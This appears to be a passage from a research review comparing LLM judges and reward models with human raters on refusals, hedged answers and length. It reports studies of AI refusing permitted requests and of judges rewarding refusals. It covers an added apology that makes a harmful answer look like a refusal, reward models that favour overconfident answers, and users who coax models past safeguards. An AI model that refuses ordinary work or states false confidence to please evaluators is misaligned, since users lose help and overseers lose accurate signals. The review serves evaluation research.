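Users penalized ethical refusals more than technical ones, while both judges penalized technical refusals more. General leniency toward refusals can't explain this, because GPT-4o was no more lenient than users on technical refusals and Llama was harsher. On ethical refusals alone, GPT-4o was 21 points more lenient than users and Llama was 9 points more lenient. The two judges look more alike when each is measured against its own treatment of technical refusals, with shifts of about 20 points for GPT-4o and 18 for Llama.

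Answers with disclaimers lose 6 to 9 points with users, 5 or 6 with GPT-4o and 11 or 12 with Llama. Users and the model judges disagree much more about refusals for ethical reasons than about disclaimers.

### Why a judge might go easier on ethical refusals

Pasch proposes a cause called alignment signaling. Developers train chatbots to decline harmful requests, so a chatbot acting as a judge may treat an ethical refusal as a sign of good behavior. A technical refusal such as "I have no access to live data" isn't a sign of this, which would explain why the judges weren't lenient toward technical refusals. The hypothesis fits the results, but Pasch didn't test it. A direct test would compare judges that differ only in their safety training.

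A simpler explanation may be that voters on Chatbot Arena wanted an answer to their own request and didn't get one, while the judge is reading someone else's request. A person who asks for an insulting joke about a colleague rarely thinks the request is out of line. An onlooker might, and so might excuse the refusal, but would have no comparable reason to excuse a technical one. If this explanation is right, people who read the pairs without having asked the questions would also be more lenient than the voters toward refusals of such requests. Pasch's data can't separate the two explanations, because every human verdict came from the person who had asked.

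Classifier errors are a less likely cause. Users and judges saw the same answers, and the labels were the same for both groups, so mislabeling an ordinary answer as a refusal would tend to narrow the gap rather than create it.

### Three judges from late 2025

Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith (*Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis*, 2026) found that newer judges differ from people on refusals, without choosing in advance which qualities to test. They combined 27,734 pairs of answers from three human preference datasets, leaving out questions with an objectively correct answer, and had GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash judge them.

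To find out what separated the winners from the losers, the researchers converted each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers representing its content, and subtracted one answer's embedding from the other's. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the differences. This is a small network that learns to reconstruct its input from a few active features at a time, here about 4 out of 32. GPT-5.1 read the five pairs on which each feature was strongest and described the difference in words. GPT-5 mini then applied each description to 100 other pairs, and the researchers kept the 18 features for which the results matched the feature well beyond chance.

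For each feature, the researchers fitted a short version of the axis-weight formula to people's verdicts and to each judge's. This version has one term for the feature and one for the difference in length. They then calculated how much an answer's predicted chance of winning changes when the feature is in that answer rather than in its rival, and the lengths stay the same. If an answer wins 55% of the time when it has the feature and 45% when its rival does, the change is 10 points.

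Claude favored fulfilling potentially sensitive requests over refusing them about 4 points less than people did, while GPT-5.1 and Gemini were closer to people. For plainly inappropriate or harmful requests, Claude and GPT-5.1 both favored compliance about 6 points less than people did, and Wedgwood and colleagues report no such gap for Gemini. Claude was also the only one of the three judges to disfavor answers that express a personal stance without mentioning the limits of being an AI.

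These gaps are much smaller than Pasch's, but that doesn't show that judges have improved. Pasch's classifier selected refusals, whereas an autoencoder feature captures a looser contrast and can be active when neither answer is a flat refusal. The questions and the people also differ. Claude chose the second answer 61% of the time, and this kind of position bias weakens every preference the method measures, so a gap of 4 points is hard to interpret. The safer conclusion is that the size of the refusal gap depends on the judge and on how serious the request is.

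A preference about refusals can also look like self-preference. GPT-5.1 chose answers from OpenAI models 12 percentage points more often than people did. In about a quarter of the cases where it chose the OpenAI answer and people didn't, the feature for complying with or refusing harmful requests was active, so part of the apparent self-preference may come from how it judges refusals.

### Cautious legal advice

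Wedgwood and colleagues also had GPT-5.1 judge pairs of replies from Reddit's legal-advice forum and compared its preferences with those of Reddit users. They describe GPT-5.1 as more cautious than the users, based on two features with gaps of about 16 points. GPT-5.1 favored replies that stick to establishing the facts and following formal procedures, rather than suggesting self-help such as surveillance cameras or lawsuits, more strongly than Reddit users did. It also more strongly favored detailed advice that goes beyond telling the person to call the police.

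Only the first of these is clearly a preference for caution. Many people would consider "Call the police" the cautious reply, so a judge that favors replies that say more than that may be favoring fuller answers.

A bigger problem with the comparison is that GPT-5.1 agreed with the human preference on the Reddit data only about 30% of the time. Random guessing would give 50%, so noise in its judgments can't be the whole explanation. Either its preferences were nearly the opposite of Reddit users', or there is a problem with the human preference data. If someone had reversed the human labels by mistake, the true agreement would be about 70%, the same as on the researchers' general data, and the human side of each comparison would change sign. Oddly, Reddit users also appeared to rate replies from bots highly, while GPT-5.1 strongly disfavored them. None of this proves an error, but the legal-advice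 figures are weak evidence about which side is more cautious until someone repeats the comparison with people who read both replies and choose between them.

### An apology in front of the same answer

Judges may be lenient toward refusals partly because of how they are worded. In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) added "I'm sorry, as a chatbot I cannot respond to this." to the start of answers to safety-related requests and left the rest unchanged. One answer, for example, still contained a full set of tweets promoting a conspiracy theory. Eleven judges compared the versions with and without the apology and chose the safer one or called a tie.

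The correct verdict is a tie, but few judges gave it consistently. With GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, the apologetic version's wins minus its losses came to 97% of comparisons. The figure was 83% for GPT-4o and 66% for Llama 3 70B. Cohere's Command R Plus was almost unaffected at −2%, while the smaller Command R more often preferred the other version, at −49%. These models all date from 2024 or earlier, so the results are historical.

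The 97% figure overstates the effect in ordinary use. When two answers are identical except for one sentence, that sentence can decide the verdict even if the judge gives it little weight. In a second test, closer to normal practice, the researchers compared answers from two different models and added the apology to every answer from one of them. This raised that model's win rate by 15 points with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, 13 with GPT-4o and 6 with Llama 3 70B, and lowered it by 8 with Command R. Shifts of this size could still reorder models on a leaderboard.

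The judges gave an answer credit for refusing when it had refused nothing, so their error was in reading the answer rather than in what they prioritized. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant didn't show the altered answers to people, so the experiment doesn't measure whether the judges disagree with people, though anyone who read past the first sentence would presumably notice the tweets.

The experiment raises a question about Pasch's result, since both studies used GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B as judges and refusals of that period usually opened with an apology. Wording alone probably can't explain the gap, because technical refusals often start with "I'm sorry" too, and the judges showed them no leniency. Li, Wang and colleagues found that OpenAI and Anthropic models from early 2024 apologized in more than 90% of their refusals, but that the rate was between 0% and 4% by early 2026. A judge that relied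 on apologies to spot refusals would now miss nearly all of those from these companies' models.

### Which refusals people mind least

People don't treat all refusals alike either. *Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) asked 480 people in the United States to rate 3,840 replies on seven-point scales. The questions seemed harmless, such as how vaccines work or how to make a fire without matches. Each came with a motive for the participant to adopt, either benign (a medical student with an assignment) or malicious (a speechwriter planning to claim that vaccines are harmful). Each reply was a full answer, partial compliance, or one of three open refusals. A direct refusal gave no reason, an explained refusal gave one, and a redirection offered related information instead.

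Full answers scored about 5.5 for satisfaction. Partial compliance scored 1.4 points lower, explained refusals and redirections each about 2.7 lower, and direct refusals 3.5 lower. Ratings for ethical appropriateness followed a similar pattern, dropping 0.6 for partial compliance and 2.4 for direct refusals. The type of reply explained about 22% of the variation in these ratings, while the assigned motive made almost no difference to them. However, participants were playing a role, and someone pretending to plan a misleading speech may still judge the reply as an ordinary curious person would.

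Zheng, Hu and colleagues recommend partial compliance as the best way to decline. They define it as a deliberately vague reply that leaves things out without telling the user, which makes the recommendation less attractive. Participants rated its compliance only 1.3 points below that of a full answer, compared with 4.2 points below for a direct refusal. Many of them may not have realized that the model was withholding anything. A judge that marks such a reply down for vagueness could be assessing it more accurately than the participants did.

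The researchers also scored the five kinds of reply with five reward models and GPT-4o. When they added a malicious motive to a harmless-looking question, most of these evaluators switched from favoring full or partial compliance to direct and explained refusals. The evaluators disagreed on a second set of questions, which looked harmful in themselves. Two reward models ranked the full answer first whatever the motive, while others ranked it lower.

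The results for partial compliance are hard to reconcile. Zheng, Hu and colleagues report that, in every condition, it was often the way of declining that reward models favored least, and they conclude that reward models push chatbots away from the style users prefer. But they also list it among the styles that reward models favored for harmless questions with benign motives. The disagreement between reward models and people is best supported for malicious motives, where several reward models ranked direct refusals first and people rated them worst. Even there, the tasks differed, because participants reported how satisfied they were as the person asking, while reward models scored replies to someone who had just announced a harmful plan.

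People dislike refusals even when refusing is the more honest reply. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026), participants were most satisfied with genuine answers, less satisfied with made-up ones and least satisfied with refusals. When refusals were infrequent, adding an explanation raised satisfaction with them from 1.23 to 1.91. Explained refusals still scored below made-up answers.

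### Three hard cases

The idea of a refusal gap assumes that one answer refuses, the other helps, and the person voting wants help. When both answers refuse, the weight a judge puts on refusing can't affect its verdict, so something else decides the comparison, such as tone or an offer of help with a related task. Li, Wang and colleagues found that 39% of refusals went on to provide a safer alternative. The judge may have a sensible reason for preferring one refusal to another, but its choice doesn't show whether it favors refusals more than people do. Researchers measuring the refusal gap should therefore count these pairs separately.

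Users who are testing the model are a harder case. Some visitors to Chatbot Arena send a harmful request to see which model will comply, and their votes may reflect whether the attempt worked. *EvalTree* (2025) looked at Arena pairs in which a moderation tool had flagged only one of the two answers as toxic. Voters preferred the toxic answer in 51% of these pairs, and either preferred it or called a tie in 72%. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) describes users who praise a model's replies to coax it into harmful tasks. Pasch excluded longer conversations partly to avoid such tactics, but a user can also try them in a single message.

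Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, shows how much the reaction to a refusal depends on who is asking. Models refuse some requests and answer nearly identical ones largely by chance, so comparing what users do next gives an estimate of the effect of the refusal itself. In logs of real conversations, a refusal by GPT-4o lowered the chance that the user would send another message by 7.6 percentage points in general traffic, but by only 2.9 points in a sample chosen for risky requests. Kireyev's data for GPT-3.5 Turbo include many persistent users. After a refusal, 78% of their non-empty next messages repeated or escalated the request, and 17% used tactics for getting around safeguards, compared with 5% after the model complied.

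A judge's disagreement with voters like these is little evidence of how it compares with people who wanted ordinary help. A study could check how much the flagged requests contribute to the gap by removing them and measuring it again. Whether a judge should match such voters is a question about which people to use as the human reference.

The last case is a refusal that follows a stated policy. Suppose a pharmacy instructs its chatbot never to recommend a dose, and the chatbot declines to give one. If the judge can see the instruction but the customer can't, the judge can reasonably mark the reply as correct and the customer can reasonably mark it as useless. Their disagreement comes from having different information. It would show that they weigh refusals differently only if the customer also saw the instruction and still marked the reply as useless.

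A judge's instructions can make it disagree with people about refusals. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026), which deals with training models not to refuse harmless requests, includes a five-step severity scale for a judge to apply, with higher scores being worse. A plain refusal with little explanation scores 3, one that explicitly cites a policy or guidelines scores 4, and one that scolds the user or shuts the conversation down scores 5. Participants in *Let Them Down Easy!*, however, rated a refusal with a reason above a curt one, especially for transparency, though the reasons they saw weren't necessarily policies. A judge that follows the scale would therefore penalize some refusals for the kind of openness that people appreciated. This penalty would come from the prompt rather than the judge's safety training, and a developer could remove it by rewriting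 one line.

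## Answers that admit uncertainty

A model that answers "I think it's Nouakchott, but I'm not sure" has given an answer with a hedge, a phrase that signals doubt, rather than refusing. How much an answer should hedge is partly a matter of taste, as is how cautious or long it should be. But anyone who knows the right answer can check whether the doubt was justified, so it is possible to work out when a judge should reward hedging.

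### When doubt deserves credit

Calibrated uncertainty is expressed confidence that matches how often the speaker turns out to be right. If a forecaster gives a 60% chance of rain on each of a hundred days, she is well calibrated if it rains on about sixty of them. The Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950, gives each statement a penalty:

Penalty = (stated probability − outcome)²

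The outcome is 1 if the statement is right and 0 if it is wrong. Suppose a speaker is right 60% of the time. If she says "60%" every time, her penalty is 0.16 when she is right and 0.36 when she is wrong, which averages 0.24. If she claims certainty, her penalty is 0 when she is right and 1 when she is wrong, which averages 0.40. More generally, a speaker who is right with probability p and states a probability of q has an average penalty of

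p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The first part depends only on how often she is right. The second part is zero only when q equals p, so she can't lower her penalty by sounding more or less sure than her record justifies.

A speaker who is right 60% of the time and says "60%" about every answer is calibrated, but her listeners can't tell which answers to check. Suppose she can sort the questions into two equal halves, one where she is right 90% of the time and one where she is right 30% of the time. If she states those figures instead, her average squared-error penalty falls from 0.24 to 0.15. Hedges are most useful when they appear on only some answers.

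*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) sets out how an evaluator that is competent at a task should rank four versions of an answer. From best to worst, they are correct and unhedged, correct and hedged, wrong and hedged, and wrong and unhedged. The Brier score gives the same order. If the hedge means "60% sure" and an unhedged answer counts as 100% sure, the penalties are 0, 0.16, 0.36 and 1. Hedging therefore raises the penalty for a correct answer by much less than it lowers the penalty for a wrong one.

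An experiment with people supports ranking a wrong answer last when it is stated without hedging. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024), participants played a trivia game about obscure capital cities with an AI called Marvin. For each of Marvin's answers, they could either rely on it, gaining a point if it was right and losing one if it was wrong, or look the answer up later for no points. When Marvin sounded sure of its correct answers and hedged its wrong ones, participants made the right choice 97% of the time.

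Another group saw five confident wrong answers in the first 20 questions. Their accuracy was 76% in the miscalibrated rounds and rose only to 86% in the later ones, when Marvin's wording was reliable again. A group that saw five hedged correct answers instead scored 66% early on but 98% later, so only false confidence did lasting damage. In a separate test, people treated answers with no hedge as confident ones. They relied on plain statements nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on statements like "I'm certain it's".

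These groups were small (25 recruits each), and the researchers dropped the lowest-scoring fifth as likely spammers.

### Asked whether an answer is correct

*Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) introduced EMBER, a benchmark that tests whether hedges in an answer affect judges that are supposed to check only facts. The judges it covers are now outdated, but its comparison of the same answers with and without hedges is still one of the clearest.

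The larger part of EMBER has 2,000 answers to trivia-style questions, written by GPT-4 and Microsoft's Bing chatbot. The researchers had GPT-4o produce two more versions of each answer, one with a hedge such as "I'm not sure" and one with a confident phrase such as "I am confident that". They drew the phrases from the 20 hedges and 20 confident expressions that language models used most often, and people checked that the results sounded natural. A judge model was then given the question, a reference answer and one version, and marked that version correct or incorrect. With the reference answer supplied, the task didn't require recalling the fact.

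The table shows the percentage of GPT-4's answers that each judge marked as correct.

| Judge | Correct answers, plain | Correct answers, hedged | Wrong answers, plain | Wrong answers, hedged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 95.0 | 47.8 | 53.2 | 12.8 |
| Llama-3-70B | 94.8 | 91.8 | 32.1 | 23.8 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 82.6 | 77.4 | 14.7 | 10.2 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 86.5 | 88.5 | 8.3 | 11.5 |
| GPT-4o | 92.7 | 73.7 | 17.9 | 11.4 |

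Llama-3-8B rejected more than half of the correct answers when they included a hedge. The hedge also made it reject far more of the wrong answers, which raised its accuracy on those without showing better judgment. The larger Llama model's judgments changed much less. Size and quality don't explain everything, though, because GPT-4o's accuracy on correct answers fell 19 points, while the weaker GPT-3.5-turbo's fell only 5 and GPT-4-turbo's rose slightly. The effect also depended on the source of the answers. On correct answers from the Bing chatbot, GPT-4o lost only 6.6 points and Llama-3-8B lost 25.8.

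Some of these errors may be misreadings. One of EMBER's hedges, "I cannot provide a definitive answer, but", sounds like the start of a refusal, and a judge that stops there would treat the response as a non-answer. The results don't distinguish this error from cases where the judge read the answer correctly and marked it down for sounding unsure.

The smaller part of EMBER has 823 instructions, each with one correct and one incorrect output, and the judge has to pick the correct one. When only the correct output contained a hedge, accuracy fell from 77.0% to 46.8% for Llama-3-8B, from 88.5% to 72.0% for Llama-3-70B and from 93.3% to 88.3% for GPT-4o. Even GPT-4-turbo, which had been lenient toward hedges when marking single answers, fell in accuracy from 92.9% to 86.3%.

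Verdict changes that cancel out don't affect accuracy, so the researchers also report a verdict switch rate, the share of verdicts that change when they add the phrases. With hedges on both outputs, Llama-3-8B's accuracy rose by only 1.9 points, although 22.1% of its verdicts changed, 12.0% from wrong to right and 10.1% from right to wrong.

The wording barely affected how accurately people marked the same kind of answers. The researchers took 100 of the question-and-answer items and had three annotators mark each of the plain, confident and hedged versions. The annotators were right on 87.3% of both the plain and confident versions and 87.0% of the hedged ones, a difference of one verdict out of the 300 for each version. A sample this small could miss an effect of a few points, such as the 3 points that Llama-3-70B lost, but not one of 47 points.

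### Asked which answer is better

Other evidence from 2024 seems to show that people do rate hedged answers lower. Zhou and colleagues tested a reward model that the open-source project OpenAssistant had trained largely on human preferences. They gave it questions about capital cities, each with the opening of a reply. Plain openings had a mean score of 4.03, confident ones such as "I'm certain it's" 0.82, and hedged ones such as "I think it's" −1.86. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the 5.89-point gap between plain and hedged wording means that the plain version would be preferred 99.7% of the time. But none of the replies named a city, so the model scored only fragments, and the gap might be smaller for complete answers.

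They then looked for the source of this preference in the datasets behind the reward model. Hedges appeared in 5.02% of the texts that raters rejected and 4.47% of those they chose. In direct comparisons, raters chose hedged texts 9% less often than plain ones and 8% less often than confident ones. Raters didn't favor confident phrases over plain wording. The raters therefore had a mild dislike of hedges, which the reward model amplified into a heavy penalty.

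The hedged texts in the preference data may have been wrong more often, and raters may have mildly disliked them for their errors rather than their hedging. When Zhou and colleagues had nine chatbots of the time answer multiple-choice questions and state their certainty, the hedged answers were right 32% of the time and the confident ones 53%. EMBER avoids this problem because its hedged and plain versions make the same claim.

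The two human results are compatible because the people were answering different questions. EMBER's annotators judged whether an answer matched a reference, which doesn't depend on whether the answer hedges. The raters in the preference data chose the text they liked more, and a reader can reasonably prefer a direct answer. Li and colleagues found that Chatbot Arena visitors disliked answers that admitted limits, which fits this explanation because those visitors were also choosing a favorite. No one in these studies answered both questions about the same texts, so the explanation is plausible but unproven.

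The task given to a judge model also seems to affect how it treats hedging. Hedges lowered Llama-3-70B's score on correct answers by only 3 points when it marked them right or wrong. The EMBER researchers also had it compare GPT-4o's outputs with those of the weaker GPT-3.5, in pairs where both outputs, one or neither might be correct. GPT-4o won 58.6% of these comparisons when its outputs were plain and 22.8% when they contained hedges. The two tests used different texts, but a developer who had checked this judge only on marking would have had no warning of the second result.

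A judge that rejects correct answers because they are hedged disagrees with people who are checking facts. People choosing the better answer may themselves penalize hedging slightly, so a judge doing that task disagrees with them only if it penalizes hedging more than they do.

People's reactions to uncertainty also depend on how it is expressed. In *MetaFaith*, Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025) wrote prompts that ask a model to reflect on how sure it is and to word its answer accordingly. They measured how sure a model was by sampling 20 more responses to the same question and checking how many supported each claim. When human annotators had a preference, they chose the MetaFaith responses over responses from a simple instruction to express uncertainty 83% of the time. Both sets of responses came from models instructed to hedge, so the annotators were choosing between better and worse hedging.

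### How strong a hedge sounds

A judge also has to read a hedge's strength as people do in order to weigh it as they do. "Probably" and "I could be wrong, but" both express doubt, and a judge might treat them alike when people don't. Cao and colleagues found that judges usually agree on which of two answers hedges more, but this is only weak evidence about whether judges agree with people on how strongly an answer hedges.

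Liu and colleagues added hedges to 300 short answers, had several models rate how decisive each answer sounded, and compared the ratings with how decisive people had found each hedge. The best combination of model and prompt, which used Gemini 2.0 Flash, had a correlation of 0.67 with the human ratings. With a prompt from earlier research, the correlation was 0.21. On 800 longer texts that people had rated for decisiveness, the better prompt had a correlation of 0.68.

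These correlations show that a judge can tell reasonably well how strongly an answer is hedged, but that the prompt makes a large difference. Correlation ignores the overall level of the ratings, so a judge that rated every answer as much less decisive than people did could still have a high correlation if it ranked the answers in the same order.

### Reward models and stated confidence

If reward models penalize doubt, chatbots trained with them should become overconfident. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, tested this using RewardBench, a public set of answer pairs for checking reward models. They added random confidence scores to two copies of the same answer, a high score (7 to 10) to one and a low score (0 to 3) to the other. The reward models they describe consistently preferred the copy with the high score, even when the answer was the worse one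 in its original pair. On commonsense questions, chatbots that had undergone preference training mostly gave themselves high scores, while their earlier versions gave a wider range of scores.

Leng and colleagues tried two remedies. One gives the reward model extra training, so that it prefers high stated confidence on good answers and low stated confidence on bad ones. The other leaves the reward model alone and adjusts its score while the chatbot is training:

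Reward = r + 2 × (r − m) × (c − 0.5)

Here r is the reward model's score for the answer without its confidence statement, m is a running average of recent scores, and c is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. An answer that scores one point above the average gains 0.8 if the chatbot claimed 90% confidence and loses 0.8 if it claimed 10%. An answer one point below the average loses 0.8 at 90% confidence and gains 0.8 at 10%. The method needs no answer key because it treats a high score as a sign that the answer is good. If the reward model gives a wrong answer an above-average score, the chatbot therefore earns a bonus for stating high confidence in it.

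Compared with ordinary training, extra training for the reward model reduced Llama 3 8B's calibration error on a set of school mathematics problems by 6.44 percentage points and raised its accuracy by 2.73 points. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy.

Newer reward models still penalize hedging. In an ICML 2026 paper, Fein and colleagues tested five reward models on four sets of questions with known answers. One was the OpenAssistant model that Zhou and colleagues had used, and the other four were at or near the top of a current leaderboard. The researchers measured how often each model preferred a correct answer to a wrong one, then measured again with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" added to the start of the correct answer.

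| Reward model | Accuracy lost (points) | Accuracy lost after correction |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa | 9.4 | −3.6 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 22.6 | 0.5 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 23.1 | 1.8 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 27.1 | 0.8 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 30.6 | −1.5 |

The average loss was 22.6 points. The OpenAssistant model had the smallest loss, but its accuracy had little room to fall because it picked the correct answer only about half the time even without hedges.

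The models did even worse when both answers were wrong. A sound evaluator should prefer a wrong answer with a hedge to the same answer without one, but in 19 of the 20 combinations of model and question set, the reward model more often preferred the unhedged version. On the general-knowledge questions of MMLU, a widely used exam-style test, Skywork-Llama-8B preferred the hedged wrong answer only 2.4% of the time. This preference for unhedged answers hardly depended on whether the model could answer the question. When the answer was correct, it preferred the unhedged version 99.7% of the time on MMLU questions it got right and 98.6% on those it got wrong.

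The correction in the table works on the list of numbers, h, that represents an answer inside the reward model just before it produces a score. Fein and colleagues averaged these lists over hedged answers and over plain ones, and took the difference. This gives a direction, p, which they scaled to length 1 and which stands for hedging. They then subtracted that direction from the representation of every new answer:

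h′ = h − α(p · h)p

With α set to 1, the score no longer depends on how far the answer lies along the hedging direction. The average loss from hedging fell to almost zero, and accuracy on RewardBench 2, a broader test, stayed at 70.1%. After the correction, the models mostly scored plain wording higher on questions they got right and hedged wording higher on questions they got wrong, although Skywork-Qwen-8B still scored plain wording higher on mathematics questions it got wrong.

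Removing the whole direction can also remove useful information. In another test, Fein and colleagues added "low", "medium" or "high" confidence to answers and checked how well the label a reward model preferred correlated with its ability to identify the correct answer. For Skywork-Qwen-8B, the full correction raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.39. For Skywork-Llama-8B, it lowered the correlation from 0.35 to 0.13, while a half-strength correction left it unchanged. The strength therefore has to be tuned for each model, using questions with known answers. The researchers measured the hedging penalty only on questions with an answer key, so their results don't show how large it is for open-ended requests. They also compared the reward models with a logical standard rather than with human raters.

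### Recent judges

Prompted judges still mark down hedged answers in some settings. In *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?*, Kharchenko, Roosta and colleagues (2025) had seven language models score job-interview answers on a five-point scale. Each answer had a confident version and a hedged version with the same content. The confident versions averaged 3.276 and the hedged ones 2.610. All seven models scored the hedged versions lower, and they recommended fewer hedging candidates for the next round.

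The argument from the Brier score doesn't apply well to these answers. The researchers chose hedges that were meant to sound like a way of speaking rather than a lack of knowledge, so there was no probability to score. They are concerned with fairness, and cite research in which women used 22.1 hedges per thousand words in interviews and men 20.3, so a penalty for hedging would fall slightly more on women. But interviewers often take hedging as a sign of uncertainty too, and the study has no human scores for comparison, so it shows that the models penalize hedged speech but not that they do so more than people.

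The newest judges tested for this tend instead to favor hedged answers, at least on questions about images. Liang, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders*, altered 96 answers from an older model that describes pictures. They changed phrases like "there is" to "there appears to be", opened each answer with a stock phrase about the visual information, and ended it with a sentence of filler. They kept the claims about the picture the same. The altered answers received higher mean scores from all three judges, rising from 2.38 to 2.58 with Gemini 3.8 Flash, from 2.19 to 2.35 with Claude Opus 5 and from 2.13 to 2.29 with GPT-5.5. The judges also flagged slightly fewer answers as containing invented details, a difference of one to three out of 96.

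Liang and colleagues count any increase in score as bias, since the claims hadn't changed. That is fair for the filler but less fair for the hedges, because a wrong answer that hedges deserves a better score than one that doesn't. The judges had flagged between 56% and 64% of the original answers as containing invented details. A sound judge would have raised the scores of the wrong answers and slightly lowered those of the correct ones, which could easily raise the average. The published averages don't separate correct answers from wrong ones, or hedges from filler and extra length, so they don't show whether the judges gave hedging too much credit.

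These results also don't show that judges in general have switched from disliking hedges to liking them. The earlier tests used text, while here the judges were looking for invented details in image descriptions, where careful wording may seem like a virtue. No study here gives older and newer judges the same hedged answers.

But training on such preferences can produce too much hedging. Liang and colleagues examined a public dataset in which GPT-4V, an early OpenAI model that could read images, rated answers. Among pairs of similar length, the preferred answers contained 1.48 times as many hedges as the rejected ones. The count includes words like "suggesting", which often introduce an inference rather than a doubt, but the ratio is still about 1.44 without "suggest" and "indicate". After training on pairs labeled by model judges, the picture-describing model used 2.3 times as many hedges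 as before. On one set of test images, the share of its responses with at least one hedge rose from 77% to 100%. Readers could therefore no longer use the presence of a hedge to decide which descriptions to double-check, although a long description could still hedge one detail and state another plainly.

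## Long answers and short ones

Cao and colleagues found that judges rarely disagree about which of two answers is longer. It is much harder to tell whether a judge chose the longer answer for its length or for something that came with the length.

Suppose someone asks how to divide 3/4 by 1/8. A two-line answer might read:

> Turn the second fraction upside down and multiply.
> 3/4 × 8 = 6.

A writer can lengthen this answer in several ways. Explaining why the rule works adds detail. If the question also asked how to check the result, a second part would make the answer complete. A remark that many people find fractions confusing is padding. A heading and numbered steps are formatting, which can make an answer look longer even if the words barely change. A judge may be right to reward detail or completeness, but rewarding padding is harder to defend because few readers want it. Wedgwood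 and colleagues held length fixed, so GPT-5.1's apparent preference for fuller legal advice was a preference for detail.

### Why the longer answer tends to win

The longer of two answers often comes from the better model or covers more of what the user asked for, so its win rate is weak evidence of a preference for length itself. For *DSArena*, Sun, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran a site where 779 people submitted their own data and questions. Each time, the user received two reports from AI agents and voted for the better one without seeing the models' names. The report with more words won 68.3% of 2,038 votes.

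The researchers then estimated the effect of word count alone. After controlling for which models were competing, they found that a report one standard deviation wordier than its rival had 1.28 times the odds of winning. When they also controlled for eight other measurements, including charts, tables and running time, the odds ratio was 0.81, with a 95% interval of 0.52 to 1.26, so extra words could have either helped or hurt. More charts (odds ratio 1.68), more tables (1.58) and longer running times (1.59) were still associated with winning. AlpacaEval's length-controlled win rates use a similar adjustment.

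Length may still matter, since users most often explained their choice by saying that the report was more complete, and a report may need extra words to be complete. But the 68.3% clearly can't be interpreted as a preference for length itself.

Another approach is to make the answers equally long. Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, had four models summarize 200 science articles from The Guardian and four judges, including GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-V3.1, compare the summaries. The longer summary won 74% of decided comparisons, although winners were only 13 or 14 words longer on average. The researchers then set a target length for each summary of a tenth of its article's length. A program counted the words and sent back any draft that missed the target by more than 10%, for up to 100 attempts. The average gap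 shrank to about one word, and the longer summary won 57% of the time.

A judge is unlikely to be rewarding one extra word, so the remaining preference probably reflects something else that correlates with length. The same may be true of part of the original 74%, because cutting a summary removes facts as well as words. The study has no human verdicts, so it doesn't show whether people would also have preferred the longer drafts.

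*Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) reviews earlier research that tried to separate length from information. One group measured the information in an answer by how hard its words were to predict, and attributed most of the advantage of long answers to this information. Another found that, for trivial calculations, GPT-4 preferred long answers even when they were wrong, so information can't be the whole explanation.

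### Rewriting the same answer

A more direct test changes an answer's length and keeps everything else the same. Researchers usually have a language model do the rewriting, but it tends to make other changes too. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) demonstrated the problem with movie reviews. They added typos to the reviews that began with a vowel, then tested whether beginning with a vowel affected a reward model's scores, which it shouldn't.

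One misspelled review that began with a vowel scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to begin with a consonant but also corrected the spelling, and the score rose to −5.6. When GPT-4o rewrote the review again to begin with a vowel, the score stayed at −5.6, so the opening letter had made no difference. Comparing only the first two scores would have wrongly suggested that the reward model gave lower scores to reviews that begin with a vowel.

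The remedy is therefore to rewrite twice and compare the two rewrites, leaving out the original:

Effect of length = average of (score of the longer rewrite − score of the shorter rewrite)

Both versions come from the rewriter, so its habits, such as fixing typos, affect both and cancel out. Reber and colleagues applied this method to several leading reward models of the time and found that length had a much smaller effect than a simple comparison of long and short answers indicated. They concluded that "length bias" in reward models may be mainly an artifact of the simple comparison.

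The unwanted changes cancel only if the rewriter makes the same ones in both directions. That is plausible for typos but less so for length. A model that lengthens an answer has to add something, perhaps an example or grander vocabulary, and it may remove the same thing when it shortens the answer. The method then measures length together with whatever the rewriter added.

### People and evaluators on the same rewritten pairs

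Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, used double rewriting to compare evaluators with people. They studied length, list formatting, jargon, vagueness and sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user). For length, GPT-4o answered 100 one-sentence questions from Chatbot Arena, made each answer longer and then shortened it again. Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided. The researchers did the same for the other features, with 100 pairs each, and tested four reward models and three prompted judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet). They used two measures:

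Skew = share of pairs in which the evaluator prefers the version with more of the feature

Miscalibration = share of pairs in which the evaluator's choice differs from the human majority's

An evaluator can match people on skew and still be badly miscalibrated. If it prefers the longer answer in half the pairs and people prefer the longer answer only in the other half, the skews are equal, but they disagree on every pair and miscalibration is 100%.

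The reward models preferred the longer version in 60.1% of pairs, while people preferred it in 33.7%. The prompted judges also differed from people most on length and vagueness. Across all five features, the reward models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of pairs.

But the rewrites also changed the wording and content of the answers. In the paper's example, about the benefits of exercise, "strengthens muscles" becomes "muscular fortification through resistance training". The longer version also adds a recommended 30 minutes a day and a mention of cortisol. People who rejected answers like this one may have disliked the stiff wording rather than the length.

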